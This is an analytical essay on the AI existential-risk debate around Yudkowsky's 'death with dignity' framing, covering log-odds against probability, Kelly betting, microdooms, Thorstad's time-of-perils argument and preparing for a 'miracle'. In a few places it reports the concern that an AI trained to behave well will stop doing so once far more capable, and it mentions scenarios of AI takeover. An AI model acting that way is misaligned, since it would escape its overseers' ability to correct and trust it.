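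An agent that maximizes expected log-odds of survival would sacrifice some chance of survival to avoid information. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, for an overall chance of 0.55%. Finding out which is true would lower the agent's log-odds by 0.80 bits on average, so it would rather accept a certain drop from 0.55% to 0.33%, giving up two-fifths of humanity's chance of survival to avoid a harmless fact. It would also refuse useful information. If knowing the answer let researchers direct their work better and multiplied the chance of survival by 1.5 in either case, the overall chance would rise from 0.55% to 0.83%, but the average log-odds would still fall, from −7.50 to −7.71 bits. The agent would want the information only if it raised the chance by a factor of more than 1.7. This is a bad trait in anyone who directs alignment research, because much of the field's work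 consists of finding out whether methods work.

The logarithm is concave, although the commenter attributed the problem to its being convex. Falling from 0.55% to 0.1% loses 2.47 bits of log-odds, while rising from 0.55% to 1% gains only 0.87. Log-odds are concave only below 50% and convex above it, where the agent makes the opposite mistake. It would choose an even chance of 99% or 99.9% over a guaranteed 99.5% chance of survival, although the gamble gives only a 99.45% chance overall.

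The same commenter wondered whether every kind of uncertainty should be treated the same way. Some uncertainty is about facts that nobody has worked out yet, such as whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and some is about chance events in physics. An agent that averages log-odds has to decide which kinds go inside the probability and which stay outside, and its choices depend on that decision. It can avoid the problem by combining all its uncertainty into one probability when it chooses and then converting that to log-odds, but then it ranks its options exactly as it would by probability.

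### The gambler's bankroll

The reply to this objection, apparently by Yudkowsky, defended log-odds as a guide over short periods by comparing survival to gambling. Suppose a gambler has $100 and can repeatedly make a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it. Staking everything gives the highest average return on each bet. After ten such bets, the gambler has $122 on average, but this average comes from a 0.12% chance of holding $102,400 and a 99.88% chance of holding nothing.

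Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler who expects to bet many times chooses the stake that gives the highest average logarithm of the bankroll. For an even-money bet, the fraction of the bankroll to stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, here 2%. After ten such bets, a gambler who started with $100 has between $82 and $122, with an average of $100.40, and can keep betting. Doubling the money typically takes about 3,500 bets, but a gambler who keeps going will almost certainly get rich.

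The equivalent for survival would be a reckless scheme with a 51% chance of doubling a 0.1% chance of survival and a 49% chance of reducing it to zero. Overall, the scheme raises the chance of survival to 0.102%, a very small improvement if there will be no other opportunities to improve the odds. If researchers expect many more, the scheme puts all of those at risk too.

The reply gave three conditions for playing this way. Further opportunities to gain log-odds must be likely, opportunities to gain a large amount of probability all at once must be unlikely, and the game must last long enough to reach diminishing returns. The argument needs the last condition because someone who valued every dollar equally, without limit, would win the most on average by staking everything every time, however many bets remained. The probability of survival can't go above 100%, so long runs of luck are wasted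 beyond that point and it is better to protect the bankroll.

The right amount of caution depends on how many bets remain. Suppose the gambler only wants to double the money. With a single bet left, the best plan is to stake everything, which gives a 51% chance. With unlimited bets, staking $2 at a time gives an 88% chance of doubling the money before going broke. In a discussion under *Money wants to be linear, but wants even more to be algorithmic*, one participant thought the interesting case was a large but finite number of rounds. The Kelly rule should then gradually turn into ordinary maximization as the last round approaches, but maximizing the logarithm of money doesn't produce this change. Yudkowsky thought time was short, and the fewer opportunities pessimists like him expect, the weaker their reason for preferring log-odds to probability.

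Another argument for Kelly betting doesn't carry over to survival. *Weird Things About Money* points out that Kelly bettors don't violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because they choose as someone would whose utility is the logarithm of their money. The axioms allow this because money is an outcome, and people can value outcomes on any scale they like. But a probability of survival is a weight on outcomes, and the axioms require people to value it linearly. Someone whose utility was the log-odds of survival would be like the agent described earlier, who would rather not know.

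The commenter who had raised the objection answered with conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later. Researchers who expect a series of favorable bets should therefore already have a high estimate of survival. Suppose a gambler has $1, needs $1,000, and can make as many of the 51/49 bets as they like, staking two cents each time. Their chance of reaching $1,000 before going broke is about 86%, so it would be a mistake to put it at 0.1% and expect it to grow. By the same reasoning, an honest 0.1% estimate of survival already accounts for future opportunities and implies that they are few or poor.

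Somebody who is consistently pessimistic should expect to lose bits on average as they learn more, because conservation of expected evidence keeps their expected probability constant and log-odds are concave below 50%. In the lottery, learning the answer lowered the log-odds by 0.80 bits on average. A pessimist therefore has to judge their work by comparing the odds with it to the odds without it, using the same information for both, rather than by whether the estimate has gone up since last year.

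The commenter partly backed down and suggested that a more causal model might not raise its estimate, since the prospect of good bets is abstract and has no material basis. Perhaps someone who estimates the odds from the research and laboratories they can see leaves out opportunities they expect but can't name. Their estimate would tend to rise, and the bankroll argument could apply to it, but they would know it was too low.

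The commenter compared aiming at log-odds to WalkSAT, a program that searches for values satisfying a long list of constraints. At each step, it changes one value to reduce the number of broken constraints, even though only an answer that satisfies all of them is useful. Programmers also train game-playing systems by rewarding them for clearing a level or picking up an important item when the aim is to finish the game. These substitute goals help because they give feedback long before success, but they can also mislead, since a program may keep collecting items and never finish.

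The reply ended with "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities." In the short term, it said, people pursue dignity, at least until the odds are off the flat bottom of the success curve. It described dignity as an emotional stance that makes what a good long-run plan would recommend feel rewarding immediately. One reader thought this explanation belonged in the post. It is a reasonable defense of log-odds as a habit, but it concedes the main point, that probability is the real aim and the habit is good only as long as it serves that aim.

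### When the model itself may be wrong

Another commenter pointed out that someone who maximizes the probability of survival should favor work that pays off if their pessimistic model is wrong and humanity's chance of survival is really near 50%, because a bit of log-odds adds far more probability there. Someone who maximizes log-odds has no such reason to favor that work, since a bit counts the same everywhere.

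Suppose a person gives 99% credence to a model in which nobody can solve alignment, and 1% to a model in which humanity has even odds of survival. The overall chance of survival is then 0.5%, which is 7.6 bits short of even odds. Research can help only if the hopeful model is true, so even perfect research would raise the overall chance to no more than 1%, a gain of 1.01 bits. A single logistic curve would wrongly imply that research could gain all 7.6 bits one at a time. The first bit of progress within the hopeful model raises survival there from 50% to 66.7%, but it adds only 0.42 bits overall, and each further bit adds less. A discovery that ruled out the hopeless model would raise the estimate from 0.5% to 50% at once, without making alignment any easier.

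The threshold model's steady gain in bits depended on one smooth distribution. Here, the uncertainty is split between two very different pictures of the problem, so the gain is no longer steady.

The two ways of scoring can be compared directly if the hopeless model still leaves some chance of survival. Suppose somebody gives 90% credence to a model in which survival has a 0.01% chance and 10% to a model in which it has a 30% chance. The overall chance is 3.01%. A project that adds one bit of log-odds under each model raises 0.01% to 0.02% and 30% to 46.2%, which brings the overall chance to 4.63%. The hopeful model accounts for 1.615 percentage points of the 1.62-point gain, and the hopeless model for 0.009.

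Now suppose that the person has to choose between two projects:

| Project | Average bits across the two models | Gain in overall chance | Bits on the overall odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds one bit only if the hopeless model is true | 0.9 | 0.009 points | 0.004 |
| Adds one bit only if the hopeful model is true | 0.1 | 1.615 points | 0.64 |

The project for the hopeful model raises humanity's chance of survival about 180 times as much as the project for the hopeless model, but averaging the bits model by model makes the project for the hopeless model look nine times better. Combining the models into one probability before taking log-odds ranks the projects correctly, as it did in the lottery. With these figures, the hopeful model deserves more attention unless its credence is below about one in 1,600.

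Yudkowsky had separate reasons to object to people who plan as if a hopeful assumption were true. The calculation doesn't require this, because it keeps 90% credence on the hopeless model throughout and only compares how much difference a given amount of progress would make under each model. It assumes that gaining a bit takes the same effort under both models. The answer would change if progress took 1/200 as much effort under the hopeless model, but that seems unlikely.

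### Counting percentage points

An alternative to log-odds is to measure the absolute reduction in risk. People discussing existential risk, which covers extinction and other permanent disasters for humanity, usually use basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Some use microdooms, which are one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe, so a basis point is 100 microdooms. Microdooms fit expected utility because averting one adds the same expected value whatever the starting risk, as long as the value of survival stays the same.

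Economists already price risks in this way. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Jones does not think catastrophe is nearly inevitable, and he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that even a 1% probability would justify economically large actions.

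On Jones's scale, removing one point of risk is worth the same amount wherever it starts, but the number of bits varies enormously:

| Risk of catastrophe | Points removed | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| 99% to 98% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 49% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 1% to 0% | 1 | infinite |

Donors have tried to put a price on a basis point of survival probability. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) accepts a price of about $100 million if the estimate is reliable, and about $300 million if the opportunity would not last. It leans against paying $1 billion, though it considers the idea worth further research, and it opposes paying far above $10 billion. *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* reports that other people's answers clustered around $1 billion. If a donor pays between $100 million and $1 billion per basis point, one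 bit is worth $1 billion to $10 billion when survival stands at 0.1%, and $167 billion to $1.7 trillion when it stands at 50%. No donor has the larger sums to give away, and the prices were meant for small gains at current levels of spending, but they show that a fixed price per bit would serve a donor badly.

The person who asked the original question warned in 2022 that the numbers were off the cuff and not robust, and worried that others would base large decisions on them. It was also unclear what some respondents were pricing. Most seemed to mean one basis point off the risk over this century, but one person separately priced a basis point off the risk in every year for a century, which would add up to roughly 100 times as much.

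Estimates of how many points a person's work removes are no more reliable. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum assumed that 350 people worked on AI safety, that the ideal number was 100,000, and that reaching it would remove 20 percentage points of risk, with returns growing as the logarithm of the number of people. One more career would then remove about 49 microdooms, or 49 millionths of the total probability of doom. A straight-line model, in which growing to 10,000 people removes 10 points, gives about 10 microdooms. In a third model, 350 people together remove 10 points and a tenth of them do 90% of the good, so the average person removes 286 microdooms but the median person removes only 31. Another estimate, based on the effect of the whole field, put the cost of technical safety research at between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed, a 700-fold range.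 Percentage points are the right unit for choosing between options, but using them doesn't make these estimates more accurate.

The first of these models also shows why pessimists find percentage points hard to use. It assumes that 20 points of risk can be removed, but somebody who thinks survival has a 0.1% chance whatever most people do would reject that assumption. If a career did remove 49 microdooms, it would add 0.07 bits for somebody who puts survival at 0.1% and 0.0003 bits for somebody who puts it at even odds. In Christiano's breakthrough example, he and Yudkowsky nearly agreed in bits, but he would count 100,000 microdooms and Yudkowsky 10,000.

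Microdooms also let people compare projects without agreeing on how many people will exist in the future. A defender of the unit noted that some people expect 10^20 future people and others 10^40, so they can't agree on how many lives a project is worth. They can still agree that it removes ten microdooms.

An optimist and a pessimist should value a percentage point of survival equally only if they agree about how long the danger lasts. Suppose the risk is r in every century, forever. The expected number of further centuries humanity survives is then (1 − r)/r, and removing one percentage point of risk from this century alone adds 0.01/r centuries. That is a full century if r is 1%, five years if r is 20%, and about one year if r is 99%. The more dangerous every future century is, the less it helps to get through this one, so a pessimist who expects permanent danger should value a percentage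 point less than an optimist does. Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about one critical attempt to build a superintelligence. If that attempt succeeded and produced an AI able to prevent later disasters, a percentage point would keep nearly all of its value however bad the odds were at the start.

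## If survival is almost impossible, why work on it at all?

Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of the odds could argue against working on the problem. Humanity has perhaps a 0.1% chance of surviving, which may rise to 0.2% if everyone now working on the problem does well. One more researcher would change the odds by too little to detect, and would almost certainly die with everyone else after ten years of work on an unsolved problem. The researcher could have spent those years with children and friends, or on preventing malaria, which would certainly have done some good. One commenter on the April 2022 post thought that getting other value out of the remaining time "would seem a lot more dignified" than continuing something futile.

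This reasoning conflates three claims, and answering one doesn't necessarily answer the others. The first is that the gain is too small to matter, even to someone who calculates perfectly. The second is that it is too small to motivate anyone, whatever its value. The third is that people could do more good, or live better, by spending the effort elsewhere.

### Small gains and large stakes

Bensinger replied to the commenter that giving up makes sense when the alternatives differ in value by a factor of ten or even a thousand, but that the whole long-term future outweighs a few pleasant years by far more than that. He saw nothing dignified in giving up early "because of an arithmetic error".

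The arithmetic does not even need a long future. Suppose that the careers of 1,000 people, taken together, would double the chance of survival, and count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today:

| Chance of survival at the start | Average person's contribution | Expected lives saved per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 |

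If the chance of survival is 0.1%, working on AI safety does more good than almost any other career, but if it is one in 100 million, a modest donation to a malaria charity does more. For somebody who could otherwise save ten lives, the break-even point is a chance of about one in 800,000. So whether the work is worth doing when survival is "almost impossible" depends on how small the chance is, at least if only living people count. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 1,000 careers would double the chance, and a pessimist may think they would do much less.

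These are expected lives, and the researcher will almost certainly save nobody. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* defends choices of this kind, using the example of saving one life for certain or taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If 1,000 people are drowning and the rescuer would choose the one to save at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living under the safe option and a 1% chance under the gamble, so they all want the rescuer to gamble. The essay also treats a long shot as a series of coin flips. Most people would accept a coin flip between saving nobody and saving somewhat more than twice as many people as they could save for certain. Seven such flips, each doubling the number, give a 0.8% chance of saving 128 people, and if each flip is acceptable, the series should be too. Thirty-three flips turn saving one person for certain into a one in 8.6 billion chance of saving everybody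 alive.

The chain has no natural stopping point. The essay warns that if there is always a better prize, the same reasoning obliges people to give up any good thing for a tiny chance of a sufficiently wonderful one. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and it is one reason the essay's author is interested in theories that cap how good an outcome can be. A reader of the essay suggested another reason to hesitate, which is that people rightly doubt whether a stated 1% is really 1%. That doubt is much stronger for a contribution of one in 100 million, a figure nobody can check.

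Another commenter in the discussion with Bensinger was puzzled, because people at MIRI had spent years arguing against multiplying tiny probabilities by huge values. The mistake is usually called Pascal's wager, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal reward justifies believing in God. Yudkowsky had disowned all such reasoning about existential risk. If a project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he argued, some other project should have a larger chance of an equally large effect, and people should work on that one. He allowed an exception for small contributions to a large effort, since one donated dollar can only add a tiny amount of probability. The reasoning would be Pascal's wager only if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and people used the value of that outcome to shut down discussion of alternatives.

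By April 2022, Yudkowsky thought the whole route did have a tiny probability. The forum comment *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* answers the Pascal's wager objection only for people who think their chances are reasonable. Yudkowsky's older advice to look for a better route doesn't help either. If he is right about AI, preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war only postpones the end, so every route to a long future passes through the AI problem. The only real alternative is to stop trying to secure a long future, which the older advice didn't address.

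Bensinger agreed that nobody should work hard to raise the odds of survival from one in 10^(10^100) to five in 10^(10^100), but he thought humanity was nowhere near that point. He considered one in 100, a figure he made up as an example of very dire odds, obviously far too high to justify giving up. He didn't say where between those two figures the threshold lies.

An alignment researcher in the same discussion rejected the multiplication. They would not accept a year of torture for an astronomically small increase in the probability of a good future, and might have given up alignment research if they had shared Yudkowsky's estimate. They would also choose their own child over an intergalactic civilization they would never hear from. Bensinger said he would easily accept the year of torture to produce ten planets of thriving civilizations. He admitted that this tempted him more than a tiny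 probability of filling the universe with them, but he attributed this to his difficulty imagining large numbers and an attachment to certainty that he didn't endorse. No calculation can settle this disagreement, because the two give different weights to distant strangers. The case based on people alive today requires accepting much less than Bensinger's, so it is the safer answer to anyone who thinks survival has a 0.1% chance.

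### If the danger never ends

The stakes argument also assumes that humanity will have a long future if it survives the present danger. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to assume this. He developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*, written for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

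His simplest model keeps the risk of extinction at r in every century, as in the earlier comparison of optimists and pessimists, and gives each century the same value, v, so the future is worth v(1 − r)/r. Suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it is worth the century itself plus the future beyond it, and together these come to v/r. So:

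gain = (f × r) × (v / r) = f × v

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and removing this century's risk entirely is worth one century. Thorstad tried several ways of making the gain larger. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50 present centuries when the risk is 0.2% but only half a century when it is 20%. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every future century would gain only 45 centuries if it started at 20%.

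The exception is what he calls the time of perils, in which the risk is high now but soon falls very low and stays there. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. The other faces it for a year and would do better to enjoy the remaining days.

Thorstad's tables assume a 20% risk in each dangerous century. Yudkowsky's estimate is far worse, but the danger he describes is short. Putting a risk of 99.9% into Thorstad's formula, and supposing that people lower it to 99.8% this century, gives these gains, measured in centuries like the present one:

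| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger ends with this century | Danger lasts two centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.002 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.011 |

Surviving one century loses nearly all its value if the next also carries a 99.9% risk. If the danger never ended, the gain would be a thousandth of a century, or about five weeks of life for all of humanity. That is well worth having but not astronomical.

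A pessimist about AI therefore has to say which column applies. Thorstad examined the hopes that humanity will grow wiser and that richer societies will spend more on safety, and found neither strong enough to lower the risk as far as the argument requires. In a footnote he set aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for example by putting civilization under a single authority able to manage the remaining risks. Yudkowsky hopes for something like this from a successful superintelligence. But he also set a much lower bar for a first success, an AI just strong enough to stop every rival project, and that might only buy time before another dangerous attempt.

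When a forum commenter suggested a small chance that the danger is temporary, Thorstad granted that even a one-in-a-million chance could, on many assumptions, restore an astronomical value. Those assumptions must include an enormous future. In his example of two dangerous centuries at 20% risk, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains 1.6% of the value of the safe future. If the chance that such a future is available is only one in a million, the gain exceeds the value of a single century only if the safe future is worth more than about 60 million centuries. Estimates that count the inhabitants of other galaxies easily exceed that figure, but relying on them again means multiplying a tiny probability by a huge value.

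### Credit for having tried

Yudkowsky also defended effort that had probably achieved nothing. He did not regret that MIRI had tried, even though it failed, because it would have been much sadder to face the end without knowing whether a serious effort would have been enough. He also thought better of a species that saw the danger and fought it than of one that walked into it unaware.

One way to test whether trying has value in its own right is to imagine two planets that die on the same day, one after a great effort that never had any chance and the other after no effort. Somebody who thinks the first history is better values trying for its own sake. One commenter, unsure of agreeing with it, offered Isaac Asimov's line that the good fight has its own values even if it must end in defeat. Under Yudkowsky's definition, the first planet's effort earns no dignity, because an effort that everybody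 knows to be useless adds no log-odds.

He defends MIRI on the more ordinary grounds that when it began, nobody knew the problem would prove too hard, and somebody had to try "in case that was all it took". This is a good reason to begin, but it weakens with each failure, and it gives little support to someone who has already concluded that the serious efforts failed. Another commenter imagined a person who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable, and who cannot bring themselves to stop as the evidence against it mounts. The commenter thought such a person should settle for inventing flying cars.

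Even people who value the effort for its own sake must weigh it against other things they value. Failing slightly more nobly may not be worth giving up many evenings with their children, especially when nobody will be left to remember it.

### Changing the goal instead of the belief

People often fail to do things that are worth doing. A reader who summarized the post in a few paragraphs began from the observation that people who want something badly and think they have no decent chance of getting it often do nothing, instead of whatever gives them the best chance. The summary lists three ways out:

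- **Change one's psychology**, so that long odds no longer cause paralysis. This would be ideal, but people have found it very hard.
- **Change one's beliefs**, and decide that some plan will probably work. The summary calls this hope.
- **Change one's goal** from humanity's survival to raising the log-odds of survival. Survival either happens or doesn't, whereas log-odds can always rise a little.

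Changing either beliefs or goals can lead to worse choices, but the summary's author thought that changing the goal would do less damage. Beliefs depend on one another, so a false one leads to others. A researcher who decides that their favorite method has an even chance of working will neglect backup plans, discount warnings and misjudge which colleagues are reliable. A researcher who changes only the goal still believes that survival has a 0.1% chance and makes the same forecasts as before.

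This seems right, although changing the goal also has drawbacks. An agent that averages log-odds will sometimes refuse useful information. But a person can spot that error by going back to plain probabilities. A false belief is harder to catch, because the person who holds it also relies on it when checking for mistakes.

Yudkowsky had described another cost in an older essay, "Trying to Try". People who want only to make the best use of available resources can easily decide that they have done so, like someone who spends their last dollar on a lottery ticket and says they tried their best to become a millionaire. The summary's author acknowledged the resemblance. A reply on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky had published the post, used the essay to argue against him. It argued that a child whose mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault should look for a way to get her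 out, while fully aware that the door will probably not open, and that this search is likely to produce better attempts than a search for dignified ones. The reply's author presented this as a fact about people with a similar temperament, and people experience the two mindsets differently.

Survival games are one reason to think that changing the goal might work for some people. The player always dies in the end, yet people play hard and enjoy it. But as one forum writer pointed out, players can see their progress by checking whether they lasted longer than last time. Alignment researchers can't do this, because they have to estimate any gain in log-odds themselves.

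In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described how he had taken the first way out, the one described as so hard in the summary. He regards going mad as the world ends as a boring cliché, refuses to make the end of the world a story about himself, and simply decides to stay sane. He explained that decision by describing how he sometimes gets out of bed. He pictures himself getting up and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to believe anything false about how likely he is to get up. He expected that almost nobody would be able to copy him.

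A commenter asked what people should do if their sense of meaning had depended on leaving a mark on a world that would last. A reply suggested starting with a minimum plan of staying still and dying quietly, then replacing it with anything better. The minimum plan is better than going mad, but someone still has to think of a better one, and the people who want to stop working on AI have several proposals.

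### Spending the time elsewhere

One commenter took the post's premise literally and proposed "civilizational hospice". Doctors stop trying to cure patients who are close to death and make them comfortable instead, and the commenter thought people who believed in certain doom should treat civilization the same way. They should cancel any contract to have their bodies frozen for later revival, not have children in the hope of grandchildren, and give to charities that help people now. But hospice usually begins when a patient has about six months to live, and the commenter added that delaying a hostile AI by a year would still be worth a lot. It would give 8 billion people another year, so even a one in a million chance of causing the delay is worth 8,000 years of life. Someone sure that humanity won't survive can therefore still have a good reason to work on AI.

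Economists have formalized the case for enjoying life now. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models how the risks of death and human extinction affect people's patience. People can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but not for extinction, so extinction risk always makes them more impatient and inclined to consume early. If the world has a 99% chance of ending within ten years, at a constant rate, the risk is 37% each year, and a benefit due in ten years is worth a hundredth of the same benefit today.

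Most of the alternatives also depend on there being a future, including education, pensions, medical research and part of the benefit of saving a child from malaria. One commenter estimated that the healthy years their charitable donations bought were worth only about 40% of what they had assumed. They concluded that preventing the catastrophe might be a better use of their time than their well-paid job, unless the chance of success was exactly zero, in which case they would probably go into art. Pleasure and time with family keep more of their value, so they are the strongest alternatives to working on survival.

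The LessWrong reply argues against retreating to them. Even if humanity is probably doomed and has ten years left, it argues, no theorem about ideal agents says that anyone must be glum. Expected utility tells people which action to choose, and their feelings affect that choice only through the consequences those feelings have. The reply adds that many different goals share the same best first steps, such as gathering resources, learning skills and building strong institutions, so good plans for a probably doomed world look much like good plans for a hopeful one. It suggests better childcare and healthcare within the community, prizes for useful ideas, and training for many new alignment researchers, who would be ready if somebody made a breakthrough.

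This refutes the idea that pessimists have to be miserable, but a person could also retreat cheerfully. The author rejected retreat because it sounded like an awful way to live and would waste any unexpected opportunity that appeared. The first reason depends on taste. The second repeats the stakes argument, and its strength depends on how likely it is that such an opportunity will come and that one more trained person would make a difference. The overlap between plans also has limits. Learning mathematics and making friends are worthwhile in either world, but ten years of unpleasant work on a failing research program is not.

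Yudkowsky himself fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed to have about an even chance. Now that he thought humanity was on the flat part of the curve, where extra effort barely changes the probability of survival, he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He said he had already earned a lot of dignity and could be a little kind to himself, though fighting longer would still earn slightly more.

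Yudkowsky accepts part of the futility objection here. He agrees that a smaller gain justifies less sacrifice, and disagrees only with people who conclude that it justifies none. But his reason doesn't fit his own unit. A bit of log-odds counts the same on the flat part of the curve as on the steep part, so only someone measuring progress in probability would have a reason to slow down. Nor does it fit Bensinger's stakes argument. If the future is as valuable as Bensinger says, a gain in probability 167 times smaller is still worth more than anyone's comfort, and the only reason to rest is to be able to work longer. Saving strength for a steeper part of the curve would be a good reason, but Yudkowsky did not expect to reach one. The remaining reason is his own comfort, which he gave some weight of its own against humanity's chances, as the alignment researcher who refused the year of torture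 had done.

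## What did the pessimists mean by a miracle, and how does one prepare for it?

In Yudkowsky's view, humanity's remaining hope lay in a miracle, and dignity was partly a way of being ready to use one.

### A helpful mistake

In April 2022, Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky's remark about miracles from *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* and explained that the word meant a "surprising positive model violation", not a good event of negligible probability. A miracle in this sense happens when something false or very unlikely under a person's model turns out to be true and makes survival easier.

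Whether an event counts as a miracle depends on whose expectations it violates. Yudkowsky expects that an AI trained to behave well on tasks people can check will stop behaving well once it becomes far more capable. Christiano, who replied to him in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, expects developers to keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more capable, so that good behavior never has to survive a single large jump in capability. If Christiano is right, roughly what he predicted will look like a miracle to Yudkowsky.

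People can name some possible miracles beforehand. In MIRI's published conversations, the researcher Richard Ngo suggested that developers might build AI systems that did alignment research well but were too limited to be dangerous. Yudkowsky called this one of the "more plausible advance-specified miracles", though he did not expect it, because he thought any AI good enough at that research to matter would already be dangerous. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* similarly hopes that people need to get only a few specific things right and can then use the AI's own abilities to solve the rest. It also compares alignment to the moon landing, which a single project could achieve without changing everybody's mind. Yudkowsky would accept the comparison in principle, but he thinks one project would have perhaps two years before its rivals caught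 up, which is too little time to align a powerful enough AI.

He also thought a miracle would only create an opportunity. Somebody would still have to do the work it made possible, and that would take some minimum amount of time, with competitors close behind. This is why he was so concerned with what people did beforehand.

### Preparing on the mainline

Yudkowsky advised people to improve humanity's position on the mainline, even though everybody dies there, because the same improvements would help them to use a miracle if one came. If survival without a miracle is practically impossible, then roughly:

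chance of survival ≈ P(a miracle happens) × P(people can use it)

Suppose that a miracle has a 1% chance of happening and that people today would have a 10% chance of using it well. The chance of survival is then 0.1%. Doubling their readiness to 20% doubles the chance of survival to 0.2%, a gain of about one bit. The gain would still be about one bit if the miracle had only a 0.01% chance. A person can therefore earn dignity points, which are measured in these bits, without making a miracle any likelier or knowing how likely it is.

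His clearest example was a team. He wanted to try a few machine learning ideas that needed large experiments run by trustworthy people who would not publish the results, but no such group existed. He guessed that people would need one in any world that got a miracle, so he wanted to build it immediately. He would have settled for five particular researchers at Anthropic, walled off from the rest of the company, or a group inside DeepMind that reported only to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

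Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because the work leading up to a miracle would also help people who had no interest in safety. Researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing, and each publication brings AGI closer. If a company keeps publishing until its system is obviously close to AGI, other developers already have nearly everything they need and can catch up in about three months. A secret known to 150 employees is also unsafe, because some of them will talk. So he wanted companies to start letting researchers keep their discoveries quiet, without losing promotions, years before it seemed necessary.

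Yudkowsky worried that some efforts to slow AI down would make a miracle harder to use. One guest in the 2021 discussion asked about stirring up public fear of AI research to make every project difficult. Yudkowsky asked what use a delay of three months or two years would be if everybody died at the end of it, and whether a frightened public would then block the one project that could use a miracle. He thought officials might turn the fear into an argument for building AGI first. The guest answered that this might happen, but not with near certainty, and another guest pointed out that public opposition had slowed genetic engineering of humans by much more than three months. Yudkowsky replied that opponents of genetic engineering had made no exception for good uses and had driven the science into other countries. His objection is strongest for someone who thinks almost all hope lies in a technical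 breakthrough by a small group, and weaker for someone who thinks many people need more time to work on the problem, since a delay would give them that time.

People also have to be able to think clearly when a miracle comes. Yudkowsky rejected the popular hope that a sharp shock would make everyone act sensibly, because frightened people do not start making careful decisions. A commenter under Ladish's essay concluded from this that, if survival depends on a miracle near the end, the people in charge will find it easier to use if they have already come to terms with the danger and are not panicking about it for the first time.

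### Betting on one assumption

Yudkowsky contrasted this kind of preparation with a habit he thought common among people who face terrible odds. Someone has a clever scheme that works only if a particular assumption is true, and reasons that since humanity is doomed if it is false, they may as well act as if it is true. Weighting work toward hopeful possibilities can raise the chance of survival, as the earlier comparison of two models showed. But that calculation included both models, while the person with the scheme stops considering the possibility that the assumption is false.

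Yudkowsky's main objection to relying on one hopeful assumption was that surviving worlds don't look like that. He thought most of the remaining hope was spread over ways of being wrong that nobody had thought of, and that any particular assumption covered very little of it. He expected survivors to be people who kept working in a discouraging reality and were well placed when something unexpected helped them. Christiano agreed on this point, although his reply contains many more disagreements than agreements. He wrote that even if alignment turns out to be easy, someone who bets on a particular way for it to be easy will probably pick the wrong one, so it is better to raise the log-odds of survival generally and take advantage of whatever lucky breaks occur.

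The equation above shows when Yudkowsky would be right. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of miracle, and people have a 10% chance of using whichever one occurs. Work that doubles their readiness for all ten adds one bit. Work that makes them perfectly ready for one kind, but no readier for the other nine, raises their average readiness only from 10% to 19%, which adds 0.93 bits. But if one kind accounts for half the total probability of a miracle, raising readiness for that kind alone from 10% to 50% triples the chance of survival, which adds 1.58 bits. With those figures, the specialized work beats the general work whenever its kind of miracle accounts for more than a quarter of the total probability. Yudkowsky's advice therefore depends on the claim that no single foreseeable kind has that large a share. Christiano agrees with him only partly on this point, because he also thinks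 that several independent hopes might each work out and that much of the probability of survival comes from worlds where the problem is easier.

Assumptions also accumulate, since people who ignore one unpleasant fact because it would mean doom go on to ignore the next one. If someone makes three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, there is a 0.1% chance that they are planning for the real world. Yudkowsky wrote that if expected utility ever justified risking everything on an improbable assumption, "you'd get to make exactly one of them, ever."

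He did not spell out why the number should be one, but the structure of the argument suggests a reason. Suppose that everything is lost unless assumption A is true. Then for any plan:

chance of success = P(A) × P(success if A is true)

P(A) is the same for every plan, so it cannot affect which plan is best, and a person can safely ignore the worlds where A is false. Later they learn that they are doomed unless B is also true. But "we are dead anyway" may hold only in worlds where A is true. If A is false, people may survive by a route that needs neither A nor B. To justify assuming B, they would have to compare a plan that needs both with every plan they rejected when they assumed A. People who reason this way usually don't make this comparison, and Yudkowsky observed that they don't count how many such assumptions they have made.

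The limit of one improbable assumption is a rule of thumb. Seven independent assumptions that are each 90% likely have a 48% chance of all being true, which is far better than one assumption at 10%. The relevant considerations are how improbable the whole set is and whether all really is lost without it. But allowing only one improbable assumption forces a person to choose it carefully.

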